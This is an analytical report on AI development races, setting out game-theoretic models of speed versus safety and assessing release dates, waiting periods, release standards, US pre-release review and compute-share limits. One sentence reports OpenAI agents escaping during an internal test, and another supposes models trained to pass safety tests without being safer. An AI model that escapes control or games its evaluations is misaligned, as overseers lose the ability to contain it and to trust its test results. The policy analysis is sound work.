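| Length of a lead | Microseconds | Weeks to months | No |
| Chance for rivals to win the prize back | In the next race | Largely, with the next model | Mostly |
| Reward for coming second | None | Some sales | No |
| Effect of one win on the next race | None | Possibly faster research | No |
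| Result of holding back alone | Rivals take the prize | Rivals take much of the prize | Mostly |
| Public benefit of speed | Almost none | Possibly large | No |
| Main harm | Wasted money | Danger shared by everyone | No |

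## How the prize and the shared danger set the pace of AI development

Unlike the trading model, a model of the AI race has to include the danger that each team's racing creates for others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that does. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and each decides how careful to be. A team's score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a level of 80% has a 20% chance of causing one.

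Suppose two teams each have a skill level equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Neither knows its own skill, and each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If both take precautions that would give the winner an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, a team that lowers its precautions by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. Winning is worth 80% of a certain success, so the team gains 0.8 points. It loses 0.5 points from the extra risk, which matters only in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Both teams keep cutting precautions until they reach 50%, where disaster is as likely as success.

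With five teams, each expects to bear the extra risk only a fifth of the time, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But if there are two teams and they mind losing half as much, neither cuts its precautions.

### Racing for something with a negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When more companies share the same total resources, they shift some of the total from safety to speed, and disaster becomes more likely. Presumably this is partly because a company with many rivals is less likely to be the one that builds AGI, so its own safety work is less likely to matter.

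Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Suppose three companies are racing. For each of them, winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is worth −200. The chance of catastrophe is 40%. Even a company certain to win would expect to lose 20, because a 60% chance of gaining 100 doesn't make up for a 40% chance of losing 200. With a one-in-three chance of winning, each company expects to lose 60.

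All three companies would be better off if nobody raced. But if one drops out and the other two carry on just as dangerously, its expected loss rises from 60 to 80. Dropping out would leave it better off only if doing so cut the chance of catastrophe to below 30%.

Grace argued that a developer who expected to lose control of its next system would have no selfish reason to build it first. In this example, her argument holds only if catastrophe is certain. At any lower risk, a company that can't change the danger does better by joining the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating AGI as an investment that a company can make now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies race at an expected loss.

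In some models, competition can instead make players more cautious. Polborn (2025) analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it crosses an unknown threshold. There, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make companies release AI too early, but can also make them wait too long because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments.

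### What one more month is worth

These models explain why developers might hurry, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much they would hurry during an imagined "takeoff period". The period starts when AI can automate the engineering of new models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. If any developer causes a catastrophe, all of them lose what they stood to gain.

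Delay can help because safety research continues in the meantime and makes every later AI system less dangerous. In the model, a year of this research cuts the danger at each later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means spending more months with AI systems that are already dangerous.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it hasn't struck already. Hazards add up, so at 1% a month the total after a year is 12%, which corresponds to an 11% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay reduces that total.

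| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's main case |
|---|---|---|
| V | Total hazard saved if every developer takes one more month | Depends on the pace |
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Loss in value when a payoff comes a month later | 0.25% |
| k | How strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |
| p | The prize as a share of everything the industry stands to gain | 0.5 |

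With k at 0.075, each month of head start improves a developer's odds against a rival by about 8%. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% when all three are level.

Suppose that if there is no catastrophe, each of the three developers will be worth 100, and one of them will also win a prize of 300. The industry stands to gain 600, half of it from the prize, so p is 0.5. Each developer expects 200, which is its own 100 plus a one-in-three chance of the prize.

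A common rule makes all three wait a month. Nobody's odds of winning change, so the only cost is getting paid later, which takes 0.25% off each developer's 200. The delay is worthwhile if it saves at least that much hazard:

V ≥ r

A developer that waits a month alone also loses 0.25% of its expected payoff, or half a unit, from the delay. But its chance of winning the prize falls by k × 1/N × (N − 1)/N, which is 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, so it loses another 5 units. Its total loss is 5.5 units, or 2.75% of its expected payoff.

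It also gets less safety in return. Only its own models become less dangerous, and they account for a third of the industry's hazard, so the month saves it V/3. For any number of developers, waiting alone is worthwhile if:

V / N ≥ r + k(N − 1)p / N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a racing developer to accept one more month of delay:

V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p

With Gan's numbers, the right side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Of the 0.75%, 0.25% is the ordinary loss from waiting, which also counts under a common rule. The other 0.5% comes from the hazard externality, since each developer ignores the danger it poses to the other two. The 7.5% comes from the contest incentive.

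Suppose waiting another month would reduce the hazard by 1%. If a common rule made every developer wait, each would gain 2 units of safety and lose half a unit from the delay. A developer that waited alone would gain about 0.7 units and lose 5.5, so neither it nor its rivals wait.

### How much faster developers race

Developers delay until the downsides of waiting another month would outweigh the benefits. The table shows how long they delay when both the prize and the shared danger influence them, when only one does, and when they all follow a common rule.

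| Case | Smallest V that justifies another month | Computing power used for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest incentive | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan doesn't report the 37 months, which follows from the paper's formula for how research spending affects arrival dates.

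In the model, developers can finish using only 0.06% of their computing power because the total doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months they have almost 2,900 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than they owned in total at the start. Real companies might buy far fewer chips if they were hardly allowed to use them for research, and the delay would then be longer.

The slow pace is also possible only if developers are willing to wait more than four extra years. If a common rule can delay them by no more than 12 months, it can reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%.

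The figures for racing are mostly assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the three companies from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are judgments rather than measurements. Gan also assumed that racing developers would use half their computing power for research, and chose k so that the model would produce that result.

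At that pace, the value of a month is 8.3%. Impatience and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 percentage points of that, so the contest incentive would have to account for the other 7.5 or so for profit-seeking developers to race that fast in such a dangerous situation. Nobody has measured how strong the contest incentive is.

If the contest were half as decisive, the race would take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were twice as decisive, developers would use all the computing power not reserved for safety, finish in about 15 months and face an 81% chance of catastrophe. Customers switched easily between models in 2026, which suggests that a head start may not be very decisive, at least for ordinary commercial products.

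The benefit of delay is also a matter of judgment. The AI Futures Project's example supposes that a government cap on risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow development.

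### Why the order of removal matters

Together, the contest incentive and the hazard externality raise the chance of catastrophe from 6% to 75%. The share of that increase attributed to the contest incentive depends on which of the two is added to the calculation first.

Removing both the contest incentive and the hazard externality lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest incentive first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points, or 91%. Removing it after the hazard externality lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which is only 27 points, or 39%.

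The answers differ because the effects of the two forces multiply. A developer that ignores its rivals but dislikes waiting will accept a month's delay only if it removes at least 0.25% of hazard. The contest makes the developer lose eleven times as much from delay, which raises the threshold to 2.75%. A developer that also counts only a third of the danger it creates needs three times as much safety to justify the same delay, which raises the threshold to 8.25%. Whichever force is removed first accounts for most of the slowdown, because the race is already much slower when the second is removed. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the slowdown.

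The contest matters less when AI is less dangerous. Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule would reduce that chance to about 4%, and removing the contest incentive alone would reduce it to about 10%. The contest incentive accounts for 69% of the reduction under the common rule if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average.

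If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, removing the contest incentive would not slow the assumed race at all, because each developer counts so little of the danger that impatience alone would make it go at full speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for AI catastrophe. Those estimates cover AI futures in general, and a full-speed takeoff is probably more dangerous than the average one. But anyone who thinks the risk at full speed is that low should expect very little from a rule that only removes the prize.

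### The number of developers

Adding firms to the trading model doesn't change the total waste, but adding developers to Gan's model makes the race more dangerous.

| Developers | Smallest V that justifies another month | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

When a new developer joins, each developer has one more rival to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the industry's danger. The table assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds danger, having more rivals doesn't always make each one go faster, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

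Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument, while Polborn's earlier model contradicts it. The models make different assumptions about where the danger comes from, and there is no evidence from real AI catastrophes to choose between them. A merger that reduced the number of developers would also reduce competition on price and quality, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out.

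### Whether rivals can hold back together

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep to it, whereas real companies watch one another and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Danger arises only when the more advanced company is ahead of a safety threshold, which represents the level of AI that safety research and public institutions can cope with. The threshold keeps rising, but more slowly than a company can advance at full speed. If both companies move exactly as fast as the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, they can keep developing AI without danger.

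Suppose a company developing at full speed raises its own profits by 2% a month and lowers its rival's by 1%. If both companies race, each company's profits grow by 1% a month. If both pace themselves to the threshold, which rises at half of full speed, each company's profits grow by 0.5% a month. Going beyond the threshold brings a constant monthly risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

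When that risk is below 0.5% a month, racing adds more to profits than the danger takes away, so both companies race. They would prefer racing to pacing even if they could make a binding agreement.

When the risk is above 1% a month, racing indefinitely no longer makes sense, even against a rival that never slows down. A company that is slightly ahead can pace until its rival catches up, giving up 1% of profit growth to avoid a larger risk. Pacing is stable because neither company gains by racing ahead.

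Between 0.5% and 1%, the companies could either both pace or both race. Both would rather pace, but each should race if it expects the other to, so both can end up racing even if neither is greedy or mistaken.

Fudenberg and Koh give a numerical example near the top of this middle range. A company that is slightly ahead slows to the safe pace while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader loses about 1.5% of what it would have earned by racing throughout. If the rival slows down too, the same formulas imply that the leader gains about 7%. The leader would therefore expect to gain from slowing down even if it thought its rival had only a one-in-five chance of following. Nearer the bottom of the range, slowing down is less attractive.

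Faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up less growth by keeping to the threshold. But if the companies are already too far past the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long pause with dangerous models in use, and the leader prefers to keep racing. In this model, companies that wait too long to slow down may lose the chance to do it by mutual restraint.

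### Progress that rivals can't see

Because developers keep some models unreleased, Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see each other's progress only after a delay. A company could promise to pace, race in secret for several months, and keep its lead even after its rival found out. If the threshold rises at half speed and the delay is six months, the company would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development.

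The longest delay that still allows pacing depends on the danger. In the example with profits growing by 2% and falling by 1%, suppose the companies also value next month's profits 2% less than this month's. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these limits:

| Monthly risk of disaster when racing | Longest delay at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | None |
| 0.55% | 7 months |
| 0.6% | 14 months |
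| 0.75% | 43 months |

The companies in this example are invented, so the limits can't be used to estimate how quickly real developers must detect cheating. But they show why inspections would matter most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the danger is high, pacing can last however long it takes to detect cheating, because secretly racing ahead is a bad idea anyway. Pacing fails when the danger is low, even if everything is visible.

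Armstrong and colleagues had found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, telling each team both teams' skill levels raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. But the teams in their model make only one decision, so they can't use the information to punish a rival that breaks a promise. Visibility helps the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can punish a rival this way.

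Visibility isn't always enough, because companies must also trust each other to stop. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines a case where a company that stops can never restart.

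Suppose the danger of going further eventually outweighs the profit. If both companies are known to be rational and can see at once when the other stops, they will always stop by a predictable point. But both may race until disaster strikes if they learn of a stop slowly enough. They may also do so, even if they learn of it quickly, when each thinks the other is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop.

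Better monitoring can make companies less likely to stop when trust between them is moderate. A company that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because a company that stops can count on its rival to follow almost immediately.

### If the prize disappeared

Removing the prize ends the race in the trading model, but AI developers would still want to finish sooner because their own products would start earning sooner. In Gan's model, removing the prize relaxes the condition for accepting another month of delay from V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)p to V ≥ Nr, while a common rule requires only V ≥ r. With three developers and no prize, each deciding alone would still demand three times as much safety for a month of delay as they would all accept together. As a result, the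 chance of catastrophe falls to 12% without the prize and to 6% under a common rule.

Removing the prize would do more in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the example, a company's progress raises its profits by 2% a month, and half of that gain comes at its rival's expense. If a rule ended this transfer, progress would raise a company's profits by only 1% and take nothing from its rival. A company slightly ahead would then give up only 0.5% of growth by pacing, so racing without end would no longer be worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%. The range in which companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants would vanish, though they would still race at risks below 0.5%.

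A monthly risk just below 0.5% adds up to nearly a 6% chance of disaster over a year, which most people would not accept for two companies' profits. The companies accept it because they count only their own losses. Even a common rule has this flaw if the developers design it for their own benefit. Gan's common rule includes all the danger developers create for one another but none of the danger to anybody else, and it leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner.

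Suppose the developers together stand to gain $6 trillion, and a catastrophe would cost everyone else another $54 trillion. A month's delay costs the developers 0.25% of their gain, or $15 billion, so under their own rule it must reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.25 percentage points. If the delay cost the public nothing, a reduction of just 0.025 points would justify it for society as a whole. But if the public also lost $135 billion by getting new medicines and other benefits a month later, the reduction would again have to be 0.25 points. If the public lost more than that, the developers' rule would make development too slow for everyone else.

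## Rules about when a model may be released

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model much more easily than they can see what it is developing, so the simplest way to copy the trading rules is to regulate release dates. A fixed date on which every company may release models would be the equivalent of a batch auction, and a compulsory wait before each release would be the equivalent of a speed bump.

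### Fixed release dates

Suppose companies may launch new models only on set dates, T weeks apart. One company finishes its model d weeks before its rival, where d is less than T, and each launches on the first date after it finishes. The calculation below is original to this report, but it starts from the same fraction, d/T, as the calculation for batch auctions.

If the companies' finishing times have nothing to do with the calendar, there is a d/T chance that a release date falls between them. When one does, the leader launches on that date and sells alone for T weeks, until the rival can launch on the next. Otherwise, both launch on the same day. The leader's expected time alone is therefore:

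(d / T) × T = d

Suppose companies may release models only on fixed dates 12 weeks apart, and one company finishes its model 2 weeks before its rival. There is a one-in-six chance that a release date falls within those 2 weeks, which gives the leader 12 weeks alone on the market. Otherwise, both companies release on the same date. The leader therefore gets 2 weeks alone on average, the same as without the rule, because each company waits an average of 6 weeks for the next date.

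Fixed release dates can still weaken the contest incentive, depending on how the prize grows with time alone. The table shows how much more the leader expects to gain than its rival does in three cases.

| How the prize depends on time alone | No rule | Dates 12 weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: $600 million for being first, split if both launch together | $600 million | $100 million |
| Proportional: $10 million for each day alone | $140 million | $140 million |
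| Accelerating: twice as long alone is worth four times as much | $140 million | $840 million |

In the first case, the leader wins the whole prize one time in six and half of it otherwise, so its expected winnings are $350 million and its rival's are $250 million. A sniper's prize is like this, because a price jump is worth the same however long the exchange waits before its next auction.

Part of an AI developer's prize may also be fixed, such as the publicity for releasing the first model of a new type. But when customers can switch easily, the extra sales last about as long as the lead does, as in the second case. The third case fits better if a period as the only seller lets a company sign up customers who then can't easily leave, or pay for research that extends its lead. Fixed release dates would then intensify the race.

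Fixed release dates also have less effect when leads are long. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed one. If release dates were 12 weeks (84 days) apart, two models with that gap would never come out on the same date.

Traders can't choose when news breaks, but an AI company has some control over when it finishes a model, and it would know the release dates in advance. Suppose a company needs one more day of safety testing than the next date allows, and its rival is ready. Without the rule, taking the extra day would give the rival one more day alone, worth $10 million in the second case. With the rule, it would give the rival 84 days, worth $840 million, so the company would have a strong reason to skip that day of testing. A company that finished early could use the spare weeks for more testing, but it could also use them to make its model more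 capable.

Whoever ran the system could keep the release dates secret, much as Cboe's European auctions last for a random time. Companies could then no longer aim for a date, but the leader and its rival would still wait equally long on average. The leader could therefore expect to be the only one with a released model for just as long as if the dates were public.

Companies already release models close together, without a rule requiring it. Qi points out that OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic all released models between 12 and 24 November 2025. Qi sees this as a sign of racing, although one busy fortnight could be a coincidence.

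### Waiting periods

Qi also models a compulsory wait. Two companies develop similar models, and each decides when to release. Quality, q, rises quickly at first and then more slowly towards a maximum of 1. After t years of development it is:

q(t) = 1 − e^(−t)

Qi leaves the unit of time open, but years make the example easier to follow. Suppose the first company to release gets 60% of the market, the second gets 40%, and both discount future income at 10% a year. A company's payoff is then:

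market share × q(t) × e^(−0.1t)

Waiting improves the model but postpones the income. A company with no rival would release after 2.40 years, with a quality of 0.91. A company that lets its rival release first can still wait that long and reach the same quality, but it gets only 40% of the market and a payoff of 0.29.

Releasing first is worth more than releasing second at any time from just after 0.72 years until well after 2.40 years. If one company plans to release at 2.40 years, the other does better by releasing slightly earlier, which gives the first a reason to go earlier still. The planned release keeps moving earlier until it reaches 0.72 years, when going first no longer has an advantage. Competition therefore brings the first release forward by 1.68 years and cuts its quality from 0.91 to 0.51.

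Suppose a regulator makes each company submit its finished model and wait 0.3 years before releasing it, without changing it in the meantime. Qi concludes that companies would submit 0.3 years earlier to keep the same release date. They would stop work at 0.42 years, when quality is 0.34, and the public would get a worse model on the same day.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the payoffs in Qi's own model. The wait postpones everyone's income equally, so it lowers the payoffs from going first and second by the same 3%. The two payoffs are still equal at 0.72 years, so the first company submits its model then and releases it at 1.02 years, with the same quality of 0.51. As with an equal delay on an exchange, everything happens later and the value of being ahead is almost unchanged.

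Quality would fall to 0.34 only if the company could not move its launch date, perhaps because it was determined to match a rival in a country without the rule. Even then, the company would do better by coming second with a much better model, for a payoff of 0.28, than by launching just ahead of the rival, for a payoff of 0.19.

If companies could keep improving their models during the wait, they would submit at 0.42 years, carry on working and release at 0.72 years as before. Only a wait longer than 0.72 years would then make any difference.

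| Case | Submission (years) | First release (years) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wait with a frozen model, as Qi concludes | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Wait with a frozen model, as Qi's payoffs imply | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Wait with continued work | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Qi takes the idea of a frozen model from drug regulation, where a company can't reformulate a drug during its review. An AI product is easier to change, because much of its safety depends on software around the model, such as programs that check answers before users see them.

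Two episodes from the summer of 2026 suggest that companies would use a waiting period to work on this software. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. Its *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says that expert testers would keep looking for weaknesses during this preview, and that customers' feedback would help reduce unnecessary refusals. Anthropic had to withdraw its Fable 5 model for almost three weeks, and according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the model came back with new safeguards. Some users thought it performed worse.

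Neither episode was a formal review with a ban on changes. A regulator could ban changes during a review, but that would defeat much of the review's purpose, which is to find faults the company can then fix. Allowing fixes and repeating the tests they might affect would be more sensible.

### Standards that a model must meet

A company can't meet a minimum standard just by submitting its model early. In the same example, a required quality of 0.80 would keep both companies from releasing before 1.61 years. Neither would then need to worry that its rival could get ahead by releasing an unfinished model.

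To find the best standard, Qi assumes that a model of quality q does harm equal to (1 − q)², so poor models do disproportionate damage. The best standard for society is then a required quality of 0.93, with release at 2.64 years. Most of the improvement comes from ending the race, since a company with no rival would wait until 2.40 years for its own profit.

Making companies pay for the harm does less, because they still race. In an example where the first company to release gets 70% of the market, Qi finds that such a charge delays release only from 0.38 years to 0.78 years.

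A standard below 0.51 would have no effect in the 60% example, because companies would exceed it anyway. A standard that is too high keeps useful models from the public. Under Qi's assumptions, a standard of 0.70 would lose 35% of the benefit that the best standard brings, while a standard of 0.99 would delay release to 4.6 years and lose only 11%. Being too strict therefore does less harm than being too lenient in this example, but that might not hold if a delay kept a life-saving drug from patients.

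The model also equates quality with safety, so more development always makes an AI system less harmful. But more development can make a frontier system better at hacking or designing weapons. A release standard would therefore have to measure danger directly, and nobody has a complete test for it.

Qi acknowledges that standards are hard to write. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them for weaknesses, but the bodies drafting technical standards under the act have repeatedly missed deadlines. If companies can't tell what a standard requires, it works much like a delay. A company may also release its model first in places where the standard doesn't apply.

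Real companies, unlike those in the model, don't all develop AI at the same speed. The first to pass a release standard would still have a lead, so companies would race to pass the standard instead of racing to release. That would be an improvement if the only way to pass sooner was to make the AI safe sooner. If companies could train their AI to do well on the tests without making it safer, the race would continue much as before.

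In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a standard of this kind. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model if it judged the risks unacceptable, much as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

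Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position. A large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. The proposal is meant to limit this disadvantage by applying only to models that need a great deal of computing power, which few small companies can buy.

Qi reports that since August 2023, China has required companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before launching them, and that the authorities had approved thousands of filings by October 2025. Chinese developers still produced the best open-weight models of 2026, so requiring approval doesn't necessarily stop an industry, but their success doesn't show whether the assessments made the models safer.

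### Minimum gaps between releases

A company could also agree to a minimum time between its own releases. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a June 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, suggests starting with a gap of two weeks. The gap would grow by two weeks after each major release until it reached 12 or 24 weeks. Minor updates would not count. Companies would use the extra time for safety testing and outside review.

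The post compares this to arms control treaties, in which rivals accepted gradual limits more readily than a sudden halt. The system would need little inspection, since anyone can see when a company launches a model. If one company broke the agreement, the others could shorten the gaps between their releases again.

The limits would tighten slowly. They would not affect a company that would otherwise release a major model every five weeks until its third gap, which would have to last six weeks. The company would reach the 12-week gap after about 8 months and the 24-week gap after more than two and a half years. In the main case of Gan's model, where the takeoff lasts 18 months, the race would be over before the 24-week gap.

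A minimum gap between a company's releases would reduce the pressure to respond quickly to rivals. A company that had just released a model could not rush out another, so it would have less reason to declare a "code red" like OpenAI's. But it might be more reluctant to release in the first place, knowing that a rival could launch something better while it had to wait.

A minimum gap between a company's releases can lengthen its leads but doesn't shorten them. If two companies take turns releasing the best model, and each releases one every five weeks, each new model is the best for two and a half weeks. With 12-week gaps, it would be the best for six weeks. Each company would take the lead less often, but each lead would be worth more, and the company would spend the same total time in front.

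Companies could also save up improvements and release them together, or split a major improvement into several "minor" updates. The post suggests thresholds of capability or computing power to decide which releases count, but someone would have to measure each model, which makes the agreement harder to check than one based on the calendar alone.

The post argues that Chinese companies might join because a few weeks matter little to a company that is already months behind, and because slower American releases could help them catch up. But the prospect of Chinese companies catching up would make American companies reluctant to join.

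### American access before release

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It directed US agencies to work with AI developers to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

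The order covers only the danger from models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of that ability. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, and it states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

If every developer waited the full 30 days, the order would leave their leads unchanged, as any equal delay would. Even if it didn't slow the race, the order could still be useful, because the trusted partners would have time to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers could use the same model.

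In practice, the government has treated companies case by case. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). GovConWire reports that officials were worried about jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic offered it more access to future models before release.

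On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected customers at the government's request. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 of them. The government approved a wider release on 8 July. OpenAI cooperated but objected to making the process permanent, because it kept the models from ordinary users and people defending computer systems.

These delays of 12 and 18 days are about as long as some leads between the top companies, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 days in first place. If the government delays one company but not its rival, it can therefore decide which is ahead. This resembles a speed bump on a trading exchange where the operator chooses, order by order, which traders to delay.

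Commentators with different politics have called the result a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the supposedly voluntary program was compulsory. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that, without public rules or court review, a president could secretly favour one company over another.

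Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration finalized its framework on 3 August but did not publish it or disclose the tests. In early November, the administration declined to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

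Secrecy makes the rule weaker as well as easier to abuse. With a published standard, every company knows what to work on, whereas a secret one gives an advantage to companies that have seen it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that these are the big companies, and that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the system has made any model safer, because the public can see the delays but not the test results.

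### Models that stay inside the company

An AI developer can benefit from a model for months before releasing it, by using it to write code and run experiments, whereas a trading firm can't profit from a fast order until it reaches the exchange. Fixed release dates, waiting periods, release standards and minimum gaps between releases don't restrict this internal use, and neither does the American order.

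Some of the danger comes before release. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July were taking a test inside the company, so a rule about launch dates would not have applied to them.

Delaying releases could strengthen the leading developer's position. Rivals learn from released models, as DeepSeek did from o1. If the leader has to hold its model back, rivals have to wait to learn from it, while the leader's own researchers can keep using it. The leader earns less from customers in the meantime, but it also needs fewer computers to serve them, so it can use more for research.

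Amodei's proposal comes closest to addressing this, because its tests would cover a model's ability to automate AI research. But if a model failed, the proposal would only block its release, and the company could still use it to build the next one.

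## Rules about how fast models may be developed

A rule about development can cover the months when only a company's own researchers use a model. It is harder to write than a rule about release dates, because somebody has to define development and then check inside the company how much of it is happening. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice and that many of the ways to do it are flawed.

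In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed four ways to limit how fast models are developed. It wrote the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. The federal government would enforce them on American companies. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which it calls the Automated Coder milestone. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. The group suggests starting with the simplest option and working towards better but more difficult ones, using either the second or the third, but not both.

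### A temporary stop

Under the first option, companies would stop improving their most capable models, including unreleased ones. In the simplest version, a company could use its computing power only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. It could keep selling its existing models but could not train new ones. Auditors would only have to check that the computers were serving customers.

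A company could prepare for a stop by generating training data in advance to use when the stop ended. Its engineers could also keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. The project therefore treats a stop as temporary, until a rule that allows some training is ready.

This version also halts any safety research that needs a lot of computing power. The project would like to exempt safety research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable.

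### Minimum shares of computing power

The second option would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The change would be drastic. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers.

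Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the shares. A company could try to disguise research as sales by having a customer use its models to produce training data and then buying the data back. The project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of how customers use their models.

The safety share is harder to police, because much research makes models both safer and more capable, and the company understands its own research better than any regulator does. The project's answer is to check whether the company publishes the work, whatever its purpose. A company that used its safety share for capability research would pay the full cost and give its rivals the results.

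But a company that had to publish everything would keep its best code out of its safety experiments, so the experiments would be less relevant to its real models. The project suggests starting with a 5% share, letting companies withhold some details with an auditor's approval, and raising the share to 25% if the arrangement works. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likes the option but sees obvious problems in defining safety work.

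The project assumes in its projections that published safety research would also advance capabilities as much as putting another 5% of computing power into capability research.

A formula from Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an idea of the delay. It uses the same imagined takeoff as Gan's racing model, which lasts 18 months when companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. Total computing power doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. If companies spend x% instead, the takeoff lasts T months, where:

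2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50 / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

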